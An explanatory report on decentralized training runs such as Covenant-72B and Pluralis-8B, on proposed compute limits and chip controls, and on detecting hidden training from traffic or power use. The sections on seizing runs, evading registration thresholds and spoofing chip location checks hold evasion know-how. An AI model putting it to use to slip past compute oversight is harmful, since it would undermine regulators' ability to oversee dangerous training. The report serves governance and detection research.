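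Text has to pass through the slices in order. A program called a trainer, which needs no AI chip, sends a passage to a node with the first slice. The trainer forwards that node's intermediate results to a node with the second slice, and so on. The node with the last slice measures how well the model predicted the text. The trainer then goes back through the same nodes in reverse order, and each node works out how its own weights should change. If a node stops responding, trainers send new work to another node with the same slice. About 745 trainers were active at a time.

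Without compression, the intermediate results for one passage of 4,096 tokens would total 671 megabits, and each transfer between slices would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis built the model so that these results always follow a restricted mathematical pattern. A node can therefore send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next node can reconstruct the full results exactly. This reduces the traffic about a hundredfold.

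Nodes with the same slice also have to stay in agreement, because each updates its own copy. Every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their weights, taking a different 5% each time, so they covered the whole slice in 400 steps. They continued training while the averaging ran in the background. A node would have lost the progress it had made in the meantime if it had simply replaced its weights with the average. Instead, it added the difference between the average and the copy it had sent:

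θ_r(new) = θ_r(current) + (average − θ_r(sent))

Pluralis's planning figures imply that each node sent and received intermediate results at about 40 megabits per second. Each node also transferred about 180 megabytes each way in every averaging round, roughly every 17 minutes. A Pluralis node therefore had steady traffic with short peaks, while a Covenant-72B node sent almost nothing for 20 minutes and then transferred a large amount at once.

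Bandwidth should become less of an obstacle as models grow. Doubling the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token) doubles the traffic between slices but quadruples the computation within each slice, so nodes spend more time computing for every byte they send. But Avraham and colleagues caution that larger slices take longer for new nodes to download, and that adding slices lengthens the route each passage travels.

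The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. Relative to the rated speed of its chips, the network processed 63% as much text as a central cluster of H100 chips training a model of similar size. The model learned almost as well as a reference version that Pluralis trained on a single cluster. But the reference used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of using unreliable, scattered machines and leaves out any loss of quality from compression. The reference also ran for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

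### The contributors to Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B had 330 contributor nodes, but the system admitted only about 60 at a time. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those that returned. Around step 40,000, a large group left at once. The model's predictions became worse but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

Pluralis had plenty of replacement contributors. Over the run, 612 clients, counted by internet address, tried to join, and 208 got in. Together, the 612 made 3.3 million requests, almost all of them automatic retries while the run was full. Admitted clients typically waited about six hours. A new node then usually had to catch up for 500 steps, or about seven hours, before it counted fully toward the averages. Removing a few contributors would therefore have made little difference, but if many had been removed at once, the run would have lost at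 least several hours of their work.

Most of the nodes used consumer chips, and 55% used Nvidia's RTX 4090 or 5090 graphics cards. Yet the median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times more than a typical home computer, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. So many contributors were probably using servers or powerful workstations fitted with consumer cards.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran all 24 nodes for the first and last slices, which provided 30% of the network's rated computing power. It also kept four nodes in each of the five middle slices. If those 20 machines were as fast as its others, Pluralis provided about 56% of the total. Contributors supplied the rest, but the run would have been much slower with their machines alone.

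### What each run depended on

Both runs depended on a few central services, and the table lists the most important ones. Neither team tested how a group would manage without them, so the last column is a judgment based on how each system works.

| Run | Central part | Its job | What a replacement would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Cloudflare storage | Holding updates for nodes to download | Accounts with another storage company |
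| Covenant-72B | Validator | Scoring updates and choosing which to average | Another machine with the scoring software and current model |
| Covenant-72B | Bittensor blockchain | Registering nodes and handling rewards | Another blockchain, or an ordinary list and payment system |
| Pluralis-8B | Admission service | Admitting nodes, assigning slices and issuing credentials | Its secret key, or new software for every node |
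| Pluralis-8B | Company-run averaging nodes | Combining weights from nodes with the same slice | Other fast, reliable machines |
| Pluralis-8B | Company-run first and last slices | Starting and finishing each passage of text | Suitable machines and saved copies of both slices |
| Pluralis-8B | Cloud checkpoints | Giving new contributors a recent copy of their slice | Copies of all seven slices stored elsewhere |

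Cloudflare could have interrupted Covenant-72B by closing the nodes' storage accounts. The nodes could have finished their current steps but could not have exchanged the results. Many companies sell online storage, though, so the developers could probably have moved the run to another provider with fairly small software changes.

Losing the validator would have been more serious, because the nodes relied on it to select which updates to average. If each node had averaged a different set, their models would have drifted apart. But every node had a complete copy of the model, so a single cooperative contributor could have supplied a new validator with the latest version. Covenant AI also published intermediate versions of the model, and anyone with enough chips could have resumed training from those.

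Pluralis-8B had a more obvious coordinator, an admission service that Pluralis calls the Authorizer. The service could check a node's hardware, connection speed and software before admitting it. It then issued a signed credential that other nodes could verify without contacting the service. If the service had gone offline, training could have continued for a while.

But the credentials expired after a short time, so Pluralis could expel a node by refusing to renew them. Authorities who took over the service could have expelled every contributor this way without touching their machines. The service's database also recorded contributors' accounts and nodes, much as a botnet's server may hold a list of customers.

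The developers centralized other parts of Pluralis-8B for reliability. Contributors sent their weights only to nodes run by Pluralis, which calculated the averages and returned them. If an unreliable contributor had done the averaging, part of a slice could have gone without an average for that round. A group without Pluralis's machines could have let contributors do the averaging, but more rounds would probably have failed.

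Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has all the weights. No contributor's node did, but Pluralis ran nodes for every slice of the model and saved checkpoints of every slice. They also acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in the sense of being able to work without specific Pluralis machines, though the company hopes to build a system that can.

Splitting the model would have made the Pluralis-8B run harder to restart after a seizure. Contributors held only the five middle slices. If authorities had seized Pluralis's machines and checkpoints, the contributors would have had to train new first and last slices unless somebody had saved copies. The split let people with smaller chips take part, but it left them with less to continue from than Covenant-72B's contributors had.

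### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for supplying computing power and other services. It consists of separate projects called subnets, and Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after presenting the model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours.

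Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves alone still controlled the network. Three people manage the approval of Bittensor's upgrades, but Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controlled all three. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments of new tokens to Covenant's subnets and of selling tokens to pressure the company. Steeves denied being able to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

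The dispute came too late to affect Covenant-72B, but it bears on how easily someone could stop a similar run. A blockchain keeps its records on many computers, so authorities cannot shut it down by seizing one server. If Dare is right, though, they could stop the payments that attract contributors by pressuring one person, whereas if Steeves is right, they would have to find another way to stop them.

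Neither side gave up decentralized training. Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work outside Bittensor. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within four days under the name Teutonic and promised a model with a trillion weights. The first model had only 8.6 billion weights, but it used a method that needs even less coordination.

Teutonic ran a contest instead of a shared training run. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, each contestant took the best model so far, called the champion, and tried to improve it with any data and hardware they liked. An evaluator tested the new model and the champion on the same text, and replaced the champion only if the improvement was statistically reliable. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, the contest completed 2,163 comparisons and produced 203 new champions.

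Contestants only had to download the current champion, a file of about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and submit a better one. They did not have to exchange pseudo-gradients or work at the same time. The winning model had less than an eighth as many weights as Covenant-72B but averaged 62.3% across 11 tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. This method still relies on an evaluator, and each contestant needs enough computing power to improve the whole model alone, which could become a problem for much larger models.

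### How large decentralized training has become

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B, this gives about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/21 of the European threshold and 1/210 of California's. Pluralis measured 3.1×10^22 FLOP for its run, about 1/15 of Covenant-72B's total.

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed decentralized run publicly known by early December 2026. Epoch AI's upper estimate for earlier runs, 6×10^23 FLOP, was slightly higher than Covenant-72B's total. But the largest of those earlier models, Nous Research's Consilience, had 40 billion weights and trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Lidin and colleagues. That works out to only 2.9×10^23 FLOP. The Teutonic model card doesn't state how much computation its contestants used in total.

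Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized training runs grew twentyfold a year, or by a factor of 600,000 between 2020 and December 2025. Computation for the leading models was growing only about fivefold a year, so if both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, while a twentyfold increase would have produced a run of almost 6×10^24 FLOP by late 2026. Growth seems to have slowed considerably, although a larger run could already be under way, and one year is a short period to judge by.

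The leading companies still use about a thousand times more compute. The largest training run with a known total, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Newer models may have used more.

The gap in speed may be wider than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network performed 9×10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 the speed of one of the largest data centers. At that rate, the nodes would have finished Covenant-72B in six days. But the batch sizes and round times in the paper imply about 80 days of continuous training at roughly 7×10^16 operations per second, about 1/4,000 the speed of the data center. Epoch AI may have counted the chips' theoretical speed, or more machines than were taking part.

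Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training networks could still grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on comparisons with the protein-simulation project Folding@home and with Bitcoin, whose miners use equipment worth about $30 billion. Even a thirtyfold increase over Covenant-72B would take a run past the European threshold.

To reach that threshold in the same 80 days, Covenant-72B would have needed about 360 contributing nodes instead of 17. Those nodes would have held nearly 2,900 B200 chips, a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands in the largest data centers. But each node would have had to download about 700 gigabytes per round, because it received every selected update separately. Even at the higher link speeds, the download would have taken 23 minutes, longer than the training between exchanges. The developers could have made the nodes train longer between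 exchanges, but this would probably have reduced the model's quality. They could also have used intermediate servers to combine the updates before passing them on, but the run would then have depended on those servers too.

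## Proposed rules on AI chips and how well they would reach scattered training

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were far below the thresholds in European and Californian law, but both would have needed official approval under the strictest detailed proposal for limiting AI training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published that proposal in November 2025 as a draft international agreement. The draft would regulate chips as well as training runs, because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips that officials can try to count.

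### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its rules for a new training run would depend on the run's total computation. The table adds some existing models for comparison, including DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

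| Total computation | Rule for new runs | Existing models of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | — |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Pluralis-8B, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24), gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24) |

People could keep using existing models. The researchers set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because developers can train more capable models with the same computation every year. Covenant-72B used almost half the permitted maximum, so a decentralized run slightly more than twice as large would have broken the ban.

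The agreement would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep these clusters only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Eight B200 chips, the minimum for a Covenant-72B node, have about the computing power of 18 H100s, so every node in that run would have had to be registered. Most Pluralis-8B nodes used consumer graphics cards and would have been far below the limit.

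Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, tips and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues insist on this search because they see the danger in the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Even if inspectors had found 99% of the computing power in the world's chips, as estimated by Epoch AI for December 2025, the rest would still have equaled 157,000 H100s, about 500 times what Covenant-72B used in an average round. Most of the missing chips would probably belong to people with no interest in banned training, but inspectors could not know which ones.

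The researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and that it is hard to predict how well its checks would work. They propose a staged version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### The problem of proving a connection

The draft's wording already covered scattered training, because its definition of a cluster included chips in different places if their owners had "networked [them] to perform workloads together". But an inspector who found one small node might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger run, as MIRI acknowledged in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

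In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), MIRI researcher Robi Rahman built a simulation and concluded that a determined developer with enough money could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using any single site large enough to require registration.

This conclusion relies on extrapolating far beyond what researchers have tested. The simulation's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and up to 16 copies training in parallel. Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used about a hundredth of the computation that Rahman expects to be feasible. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but reports substantial uncertainty about the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

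Several assumptions favor the developer: plenty of fresh training text, up to two years to finish, and nodes that all complete their work on time. Others were too pessimistic. For example, Rahman originally assumed that nodes could compress their updates 16-fold, but Covenant-72B later achieved 146-fold.

A scattered run that crosses a threshold may also produce a less capable model than a single-site run that uses the same amount of computation. In the simulation, a scattered run at California's threshold produces a model that a single site could match with about a fifth of the computation, mainly because each node has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. This estimate could be too high or too low, since it relies on a formula that researchers fitted to much smaller runs.

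### Counting memory as well as computing power

In April 2026, MIRI proposed changing the definition so that a cluster would need registration if it had either more computing power or more high-speed memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Memory limits how large a model a node can train. Some chips have much more memory than others of similar speed, so a limit on computing power alone would treat very different nodes as equal.

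MIRI estimated that the change would nearly double the cost of evading the agreement. Rahman's paper the following month estimated an increase of roughly 50% for a model at the European threshold. MIRI and Rahman both expect a developer to need about five times as many nodes. More nodes mean more purchases, premises and staff, and so more chances for someone to notice, though Rahman does not think a memory limit would make evasion impossible.

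MIRI wanted the limits loose enough that ordinary people would never break them by accident. Rahman expects the new limit to add little burden, because it would exempt research workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with 640 gigabytes of memory. It would also exempt the machines that film studios and designers use to render images, which have a different type of memory.

This seems right for gamers and hobbyists, but less so for research groups that buy newer equipment. Nvidia's B300 chips have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so five would exceed the memory limit. One server with eight B200 chips would exceed both limits. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, noted in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that most universities had at best a few hundred AI chips, shared by all their researchers. That is few by industry standards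 but would usually be enough to require registration and monitoring. A fixed limit would also cover smaller and smaller groups of chips as each chip improved.

### Rahman's ratings of the countermeasures

Rahman rated how well each of six measures would work against private groups and against states, assuming a government managed to introduce it. The burden column describes each measure's effect on everyone else.

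| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

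The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has tried any of these measures against a hidden training run. The high rating for bandwidth caps is largely theoretical because nodes could be located among ordinary homes, so a government would have to slow everyone's internet connection far below current speeds.

Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because most traffic is encrypted and Rahman estimates that a node could run on less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can easily handle. But each Covenant-72B node probably downloaded data at about five times that rate, averaged over the whole run, so monitoring might work somewhat better against existing systems than the rating suggests.

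A registry would record who owns each chip and require owners to report sales and disposals. Rahman expects it to work especially well against scattered training, which wastes some computation and so needs more chips than training at a single site. A developer avoiding the registry would have to smuggle those chips, make them or find enough unregistered ones.

Whistleblowers are promising for a similar reason. A developer with hundreds of sites has to employ people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report the developer. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Such a program would work with chips already in use because it needs no new hardware. But it would do little against a state, because one country's rewards and protections cannot easily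 reach people who work for another government. Smaller runs would also have fewer potential informants, since they need fewer staff.

The United States and Russia have used short-notice inspections at each other's nuclear sites. An inspector who searched one training node might find evidence of the others, but training that uses newer methods can continue after losing some nodes. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, much as investigators attacked both of GameOver Zeus's channels at once.

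Rahman had in mind a single wealthy developer that secretly buys all the hardware. Financial investigators have a good chance of noticing when a private company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. They would have less to look for in a volunteer run, where contributors bring chips they already own and the organizers need few employees. But the organizers would have to recruit strangers, any of whom could be an investigator or later report the others for a reward.

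### How location checks and chip licenses would work

A chip with a location check holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at two-thirds of that speed, so the distance is probably below 1,000 kilometers. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Using servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location.

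Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so manufacturers would have to protect chips better against tampering. They consider it an advantage that the method may reveal only a chip's general location, which protects the owner's privacy.

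That precision is enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore has not moved to Beijing, but not to find a particular building. Each additional millisecond of delay adds as much as 150 kilometers of uncertainty. Rahman writes that authorities could track down nodes whose chips reported their locations, but they would usually need to check the registry to learn who owned the chip and where the owner was supposed to keep it. Location checks could also raise an alarm if many chips stopped replying at once.

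A chip with a renewable license would work only while the license was valid. The license would expire after a set time, and only the authority could renew it. If the authority found that the owner had joined a banned run, it could let the license lapse without sending anyone to the site. Pluralis used short-lived credentials in much the same way, but they only admitted a node to one network, so the owner could still use the chip for something else.

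A license could also limit the amount of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which small security circuits across the chip deduct each computation from an allowance. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. A related proposal would let chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. But low-communication training was designed for slow connections, so preventing it would require a strict limit on traffic outside the group.

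Ansari argues that inspectors only need to be able to see that someone has tampered with a chip, so these mechanisms don't have to be impossible to break. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals in much the same way. But nobody has built a working prototype of the computation meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they had started in December 2026, the meter would have become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034.

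Chips already sold would mostly escape both location checks and licenses. Manufacturers would have to build the necessary security into new chips, and could add it to existing ones only if they had suitable firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Owners could also refuse the update. Scher and Thiergart suggest that engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. But someone would first have to find each chip and get physical access to it, and the technology was supposed to reduce the need for that.

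Older chips would remain useful for years, and a training run can combine them with newer ones, so inspections and whistleblowers would matter more in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras in known data centers.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would add location checks for some chips, although its aim is to stop smuggling to China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on advanced chips exported to or transferred within other countries. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), officials could rely on inspections, company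 statements or signals from the chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was one of the candidates. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three bills and that the text of the defense package could appear within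 days. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's more cautious report that Scott "signaled his support". Congress had not yet enacted the measures.

The committee's version would do little about scattered training. It covers exported chips, so it wouldn't affect a run on chips that had never left the United States. Commerce could also choose inspections instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which could give owners time to move chips. Rehman has no legal background, but the bill's wording does leave that possibility open.

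A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report violations of chip export controls and let them do so anonymously. According to Rahman, the Senate had passed it by May 2026, but it still needed House approval. The bill would not reward people for reporting unauthorized training, so Rahman proposes a parallel program for that.

### The dispute over whether compute limits can last

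In the 2024 article, Ball argued that any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. As computing power gets cheaper, the threshold covers more small companies. If lawmakers raise it to exempt those companies, it misses smaller models that have become just as capable. Ball pointed out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion weights matched the original GPT-4 on important tests. OpenAI's o1 had also shown that a model could improve by spending more time on each answer, without a larger training run.

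If cloud companies had to check only customers whose usage exceeded a threshold, a customer could also avoid the checks by splitting a training run among several companies. Ball feared that strict limits would work like the war on drugs and drive development out of sight. But he considered training across millions of home computers unlikely, and was unsure whether developers could combine data centers belonging to different companies. Independent contributors have since trained a substantial model together, Covenant-72B, though it is much smaller than the models the leading companies train.

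Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, objects more basically to the idea that "AI" is a useful name for something governments could regulate. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that what people call AI is a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. In *It's just distributed computing*, he describes AI as a general function of that system. If he is right, a government could control AI only by controlling computing in general. This is a strong argument against treating all AI as one technology, but it is less convincing against a limit on large training runs, which still depend on a few kinds of specialized chips.

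Supporters of compute limits rely on that dependence. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* makes the original case that governments can detect advanced training because it requires tens of thousands of chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train a leading model, and they think governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and could share that information to catch a customer who split a training run among them. They would have to link accounts better than the provider that kept supplying Charles Parks when he used different names.

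Which side has the better argument depends on where the limit is set. A government that watched a dozen companies would probably notice a training run the size of those behind today's leading models, but it could easily miss one hundreds of times smaller, just above the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. Transformer also cautions that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, requires fewer exchanges between chips. Companies increasingly use this method, and it may be easier to scatter than the training Heim and Pilz had in mind.

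Scher and colleagues accept much of Ball's point about efficiency. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years to keep the same protection. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Rahman assumes that efficiency would improve by 50% a year even under the agreement, and the limit would then have to fall below one chip in about seven years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers if those became powerful enough to matter, and think it would be wrong to try.

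## Detecting scattered training and identifying who runs it: what carries over

To stop a hidden training run, a government would first have to find it and then identify who runs it. Investigators did well at finding the botnets in the earlier cases, but those cases are a biased sample because they exclude botnets that no one noticed. Whether the same methods would work on AI training depends largely on how investigators got their first lead.

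### How investigators got their first lead

Some networks were discovered because they harmed someone. Fraudulent orders at an American military shop led investigators to 911 S5, and a flood of requests to a journalists' website led to NetNut. A training run does no such harm to outsiders while it is running, and a willing contributor has no reason to complain. The exception is a run on stolen chips or unpaid cloud accounts, where the owner would at least report the theft.

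Researchers learned how Conficker and GameOver Zeus worked by taking captured copies apart. Copies were easy to get because the malware spread to huge numbers of computers. Anyone who joins an open training run also gets its software. A closed group would give its software only to members, so investigators would need an informant or a seized machine to get a copy. That copy could then be as useful as a malware sample, since the software must have some way of reaching the run's coordinator.

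Defenders also mapped botnets by joining them, and an open training run is even easier to map. The Covenant-72B run was open to anyone with eight suitable chips, and its nodes were registered on a blockchain, where outsiders could count them. But its validator rejected nodes that did no useful work, so police who joined a similar run after a ban would have to contribute to the training they wanted to stop. A closed run would have no public list of nodes and would admit only trusted members.

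### Bredolab and the trouble with counting

Even investigators inside a network can badly misjudge its size. In 2010 Dutch police got into the command servers of a botnet called Bredolab and watched it for about a month before having the servers shut down. They said it had infected 30 million machines. That November the Internet Governance Project, a research group, estimated the number at about 3 million. Microsoft's security software, which ran on more than 600 million Windows computers, had detected at most 1.5 million Bredolab infections since the start of 2009, and the group doubled that number to allow for computers Microsoft could not see.

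The police said they saw 3 million infections during their month of access, and they apparently multiplied that by the ten months the botnet had been fully active. This would count a computer again for each month it stayed infected, and changing internet addresses would inflate the figure further. This explanation is a guess, and the calculation was rough. But researchers had already found that counting addresses overstated the size of another botnet, Torpig, about tenfold. They could measure this because Torpig gave each machine a permanent identifier.

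Officials could easily make this mistake with a training run. Pluralis-8B had room for about 60 contributor nodes at a time, but 612 clients, counted by address, tried to join. Anyone who took 612 as the size of the contributors' network would overstate it by about ten times. For a compute threshold, the chips' speed matters more than the number of nodes, and outsiders can misjudge speed too, as Epoch AI seems to have done with Covenant AI's network.

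### A thousand nodes among 100 million lines

Suppose a closed run has 1,000 nodes in homes and small offices, in a country with 100 million broadband lines. Internet providers search their flow records with a detector that catches 99.9% of the nodes and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other lines:

true alarms = 1,000 × 0.999 = 999

false alarms = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about 1% of the flagged lines would have a training node. If investigators spent two hours on each line, they would need about 100 people working for a year, and would spend nearly all that time on innocent households.

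The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is:

share = (s × n) / (s × n + f × (N − n))

Here N is the number of lines, n is the number of nodes, s is the proportion of nodes the detector catches and f is the proportion of other lines it wrongly flags. Raising s to 100% would find just one more node. To make half the alarms correct, the developers would have to reduce f a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

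A real detector would probably do worse than the one in this example. *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed machine-learning classifiers of encrypted traffic and found that most developers had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because they relied on old datasets. It also found design errors that made classifiers learn the peculiarities of their test data, which would make them less reliable on a real network.

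### Narrowing the list

A second test that also wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary lines could cut the 100,000 false alarms to about 100, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. If both tests reacted to large uploads, they would flag many of the same photographers and people backing up their computers.

The most useful additional evidence would probably be a shared destination, which is how researchers recognized Raptor Train's devices. If hundreds of the flagged lines regularly exchanged data with the same obscure server, investigators would have good reason to examine it. The clue is weaker if the server belongs to a large storage company, as in Covenant-72B, because millions of ordinary customers contact it too. Investigators would then need the company's account records. They could also check whether the traffic continued for weeks, since most large backups finish sooner,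 and whether anyone at a flagged address had bought suitable chips.

*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage search for cryptocurrency mining. The system first uses the timing, length and size of encrypted connections to pick out likely miners. It then contacts the server at the other end as a miner would, and checks whether the reply is typical of a mining pool. The paper reports that this second step cut false positives from an industry average of about 30% to below 5%.

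The first stage was tested on roughly equal amounts of mining and normal traffic, but mining is far rarer on a real network. The second stage works because mining pools use publicly known protocols and most accept new miners. The coordinator of a closed training run would have no reason to answer a stranger.

Internet providers can search a whole country if they know exactly what to look for. *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) describes how a European mobile provider with tens of millions of subscribers used known server addresses and patterns from mining code to search for websites that made visitors' browsers mine cryptocurrency. To search for a closed training run this way, investigators would first need its software or the address of its coordinator.

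Developers of mining detectors also have realistic data to work with. CESNET (2022), which runs the Czech academic network, published about three million anonymized flow records for this purpose. Nobody seems to have published a similar dataset that includes decentralized training.

### Experiments on recognizing training from traffic

No published experiment appears to have tested whether flow records can reveal a training node among ordinary home connections. The nearest one was inside a data center, where *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used one minute of flow records to sort 2,880 AI chips into 19 separate training jobs. The customers running the jobs helped confirm the result.

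Their method works because a chip in training exchanges data only with other chips on the same job. It puts any two chips that communicate into one group, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. The researchers built it to help engineers find slow connections. The grouping rule would fail on the open internet, where nearly every household contacts the same few large companies, because it would put almost everyone in a single group.

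In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their private data and send updates to a central server. With home-style equipment, they recorded the encrypted Wi-Fi traffic of three devices and used the size and timing of the data packets to tell which of two broad families of models each device was training.

The program's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect result, was over 98% when it had already seen every type of model in the test, and up to 91% when some were new. Encryption therefore does not hide the pattern of the updates. But the researchers did not test the program on ordinary household traffic, so we don't know how often it would mistake a video call or a backup for training. The models were also tiny compared with Covenant-72B.

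Rahman, who rated traffic monitoring as the weakest of six countermeasures, also points out that there are too many broadband customers to audit.

### Recognizing training from power use

Researchers have made more progress on detecting training from its electricity use, but their methods require access to the chips or the building. In April 2026 Ansari reported that no published study had measured how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. Within six months, two studies that measured false alarm rates had appeared.

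In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari read power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities from counters already built into Nvidia chips. They collected readings once a second from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chips, including consumer graphics cards. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

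Energy use helps detect training because it takes about three times as much computation to train a model on a piece of text as to run the model on it. The counters do not expose the text or the model's weights, so a company could accept the monitoring without revealing its secrets. But a regulator would need a secure connection to every chip and some assurance that the owner had not altered the readings.

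Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings. Their program separated training from running finished models and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The step in which the chip updates the model's weights was particularly easy to recognize. An inspector would need physical access to the machine to install such a probe.

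A single power meter might be enough to detect AI training anywhere in a data center. In conventional training, all the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this cycle even as its speed drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

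A meter would produce 288 such recordings a day, so a law-abiding data center would cause about three false alarms daily. The researchers combined each day's evidence to reduce these, and this produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. They have not yet tried the method on a real data center, and they caution that it detects a regular cycle, which other kinds of work can also produce.

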